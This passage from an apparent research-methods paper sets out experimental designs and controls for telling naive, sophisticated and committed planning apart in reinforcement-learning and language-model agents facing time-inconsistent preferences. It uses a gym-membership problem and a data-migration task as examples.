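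An agent with too few value heads may refuse to bind itself because none of its heads is patient enough, as happened in a version of the 2010 precommitment model. To control for this, the tester can withdraw the ordinary membership, so that the agent must choose between the binding one and going home. If the agent refuses the binding membership in this control at c = 0, it doesn't value the plan at all, and its refusal in the main test isn't evidence about its foresight.

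The experimenter can also calculate the agent's discount function from its heads. The gym problem creates the intended conflict only if two conditions hold. The agent must prefer to leave once it has bought, which requires 30d(1) < 16, and the whole plan must look worthwhile at the start, which requires 30d(2) > 1 + 16d(1). A single head with γ = 0.5 fails the second condition. Two equally weighted heads with γ = 0.25 and γ = 0.75 meet both.

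An agent that will become sophisticated can look naive if it is tested too early, since a policy-gradient learner with a resetting clock may buy more memberships before it learns to stay out. Testing saved copies from several stages of training shows whether the behaviour has settled. The experimenter should also start some training runs with a policy that nearly always exercises and others with one that nearly never does. An agent that stays out rarely visits the second state, so starting a few episodes there helps it finish learning what to do in that state. For a committed learner without a time input, these episodes should make up well under half of the total.

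An agent may also go home because it has learned that the benefit is no longer available. Suppose an agent doesn't discount, and learns only after buying a membership whether the benefit still exists, which has a probability of one half. The ordinary membership is worth −1 + 7 = 6, because the agent exercises only if the benefit still exists. The binding membership is worth −1 − 16 + 15 = −2, because the agent must exercise either way. This agent buys the ordinary membership, goes home half the time and refuses the binding one even when binding is free, though its preferences never reverse.

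*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) proposes a way to tell these motives apart in people. They should pay to bind themselves if they foresee temptation, to keep their options open if they foresee uncertainty, and for neither if they foresee neither. In the gym problem, the experimenter can sell a right to cancel the binding membership. The main control is to guarantee the benefit throughout training and give the agent no new information between buying the right and using it, so that an agent that still goes home isn't responding to bad news.

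An agent that simply likes being bound could look sophisticated, but it would choose to be bound even with no temptation to resist. If the effort of exercising is 10 instead of 16, naive, sophisticated and committed agents all exercise after buying, so none of them should give up anything to be bound.

Varying the benefit gives a sharper control. When the benefit is 30, a sophisticated agent pays up to 1 for binding. At 31.5, the agent still prefers to go home after buying, and it pays up to 1.5 because the binding membership is worth more. At 33, exercising is worth −16 + 16.5 = 0.5 in the second state, so the agent would exercise without being bound and would pay nothing for binding. A general liking for binding, or for more expensive options, is unlikely to produce this rise and fall.

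### Tests for language-model agents

With a language model, the experimenter can set the objective in the prompt but can't be sure that the model adopts it. The data-migration task, with an objective that halves the weight of everything after today, can replace the gym problem. The commitment device can be an order that the main agent gives to a subagent and can't cancel. Under this objective, the finished migration is worth 6 at the start, so a sophisticated agent should be willing to give up any amount below 6 to place the order.

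Before testing for a planning mode, the experimenter needs to confirm that the model's first-day and second-day preferences conflict. One fresh copy of the model chooses between complete plans on the first day, and should rank finishing above doing nothing. Another starts on the second day with the preparation already done, and should stop. If the second copy finishes, it isn't applying the stated objective with a resetting clock, and later results can't identify a planning mode.

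The main comparison puts the agent in the same second-day state with and without its earlier plan. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) provides a template: it replays an agent's actions and observations without the exchange in which the agent wrote its plan, then compares the model's internal activations. Removing the exchange also shortens the history, and the agent's later replies may still repeat parts of the plan. The paper therefore calls for controls with filler of the same length, shuffled plans and paraphrased plans. A planning-mode test would use the same controls but record the agent's next action instead of activations.

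The agent should also write new reasoning in each condition. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave models pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked, then swapped the reasoning written for each. The models' actions followed the swapped reasoning. With the reasoning held fixed, there were at most two pairs in which changing the history affected whether the model moved the file. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, similarly found that transplanted reasoning redirected a model's moves in a grid world. A researcher who deletes a plan but leaves reasoning that refers to it has therefore not removed the plan's influence.

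If the agent finishes only when it sees its plan, it may be committed, or it may just be sticking with what it wrote. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models changed their first answer 17.2% of the time when they could see it and 33.2% when they couldn't. Planting a bad plan in the agent's history can distinguish these explanations. Suppose the plan is to finish a migration that saves only 15. On the second day, finishing is worth −8 + 7.5 = −0.5 by the first day's weights, so a committed agent stops, while one that simply follows the text finishes.

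Agents also abandon plans when they have no tempting alternative. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents carried out their stated steps in order. On simulated household tasks, Qwen3.6-35B did so for 36.5% of plans with four or five steps, but for only 1.2% of those with eight to ten. A test of naive planning therefore needs a control task of the same length in which finishing remains the better option throughout. Only a higher rate of abandoned plans than in the control task can count as evidence of preference reversal.

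To test foresight, the experimenter asks the model on the first day what it will do on the second. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) similarly asks a model to predict what it will conclude about an ethical dilemma after reasoning. The question could make the agent more foresighted, so the experimenter should ask it in only one of two groups of runs. A separate copy of the model can make forecasts for the group that isn't asked.

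Models generally predict their own behaviour poorly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would behave in certain ways across nine evaluations, then measured what they did. When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" were just as accurate, at 0.28. Models also described themselves too favourably. If giving up looks like a fault, an agent might overestimate its persistence and start plans it won't finish.

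The test should also ask the agent to predict what AI agents in general would do, because its forecast of its own behavior may rest on general knowledge. Such a forecast can still make the agent sophisticated, but it may be wrong if the agent behaves unusually. The strongest evidence of sophistication would be an agent that declines a task when it can't commit itself to finishing, because it correctly expects to stop partway, but starts the task when it can.

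Textbook examples create another problem, because a model may know that hyperbolic discounters waste gym memberships and answer from that knowledge. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this kind of effect by naming a famous psychology experiment in only some prompts and by using both standard and invented content. In a conformity experiment, gpt-oss-120B never followed a group's wrong answer when the prompt didn't name the study. When the prompt did name it, the model followed the group 83.3% of the time on the standard task and 39.2% of the time with invented content.

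The gym problem needs the same four versions. Two would mention research on time inconsistency, and two would present an ordinary task. In each pair, one version would use the gym and the other an unfamiliar activity with the same payoffs. An agent that recognises the problem may still not recall the expected result. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reports that two models usually recognised a well-known trust game but failed to reproduce what people did in it. Paraphrasing and anonymising two studies changed the models' scores by at most 5.2 percentage points.

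Each condition needs many runs in fresh contexts, with the options in random order. If a behaviour never appears in 60 independent runs, its true rate is probably below 5%. But 60 runs of one wording are weak evidence about other wordings, so the experimenter should spread the runs across many wordings.

The timing of choices within a run can also help. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 runs in which an agent could take a reward of 1 at any of 20 steps or wait for a reward of 2 at the end. About 6% of agents took the smaller reward at the first step, and 17.6% had done so by the end. Most of these choices therefore came after the first step, and those fit none of the three modes. The larger reward is discounted less as it gets closer, so an agent that waits at the first step should keep waiting, whether it is naive, sophisticated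 or committed.

Bogdanov and colleagues estimated the chance, at each step, that an agent still waiting would give up. The same analysis would suit a longer version of the migration task that puts the demanding work late in the plan. If agents plan naively, the number of abandoned plans should jump when that work becomes due, whereas random lapses should be spread more evenly.

The table lists results that would count against each explanation of a language model's behaviour, provided they recur across wordings and occur more often than in the control tasks.

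| Explanation | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Naive planning | The agent gives something up to place the binding order, or declines to start because it expects to stop |
| Sophisticated planning | It keeps preparing and then stopping, or it refuses a binding order that costs less than 6 but accepts it when the only alternative is doing nothing |
| Committed planning | It can see the start date and its first-day objective, but stops although nothing has changed |
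| No conflict over time | Fresh copies rank finishing first on the first day and stopping first on the second, with the same information |
| Following written text | It finishes after a good plan but drops a planted bad one |
| Recall of a textbook result | The behaviour is just as common with invented content and no mention of the research |
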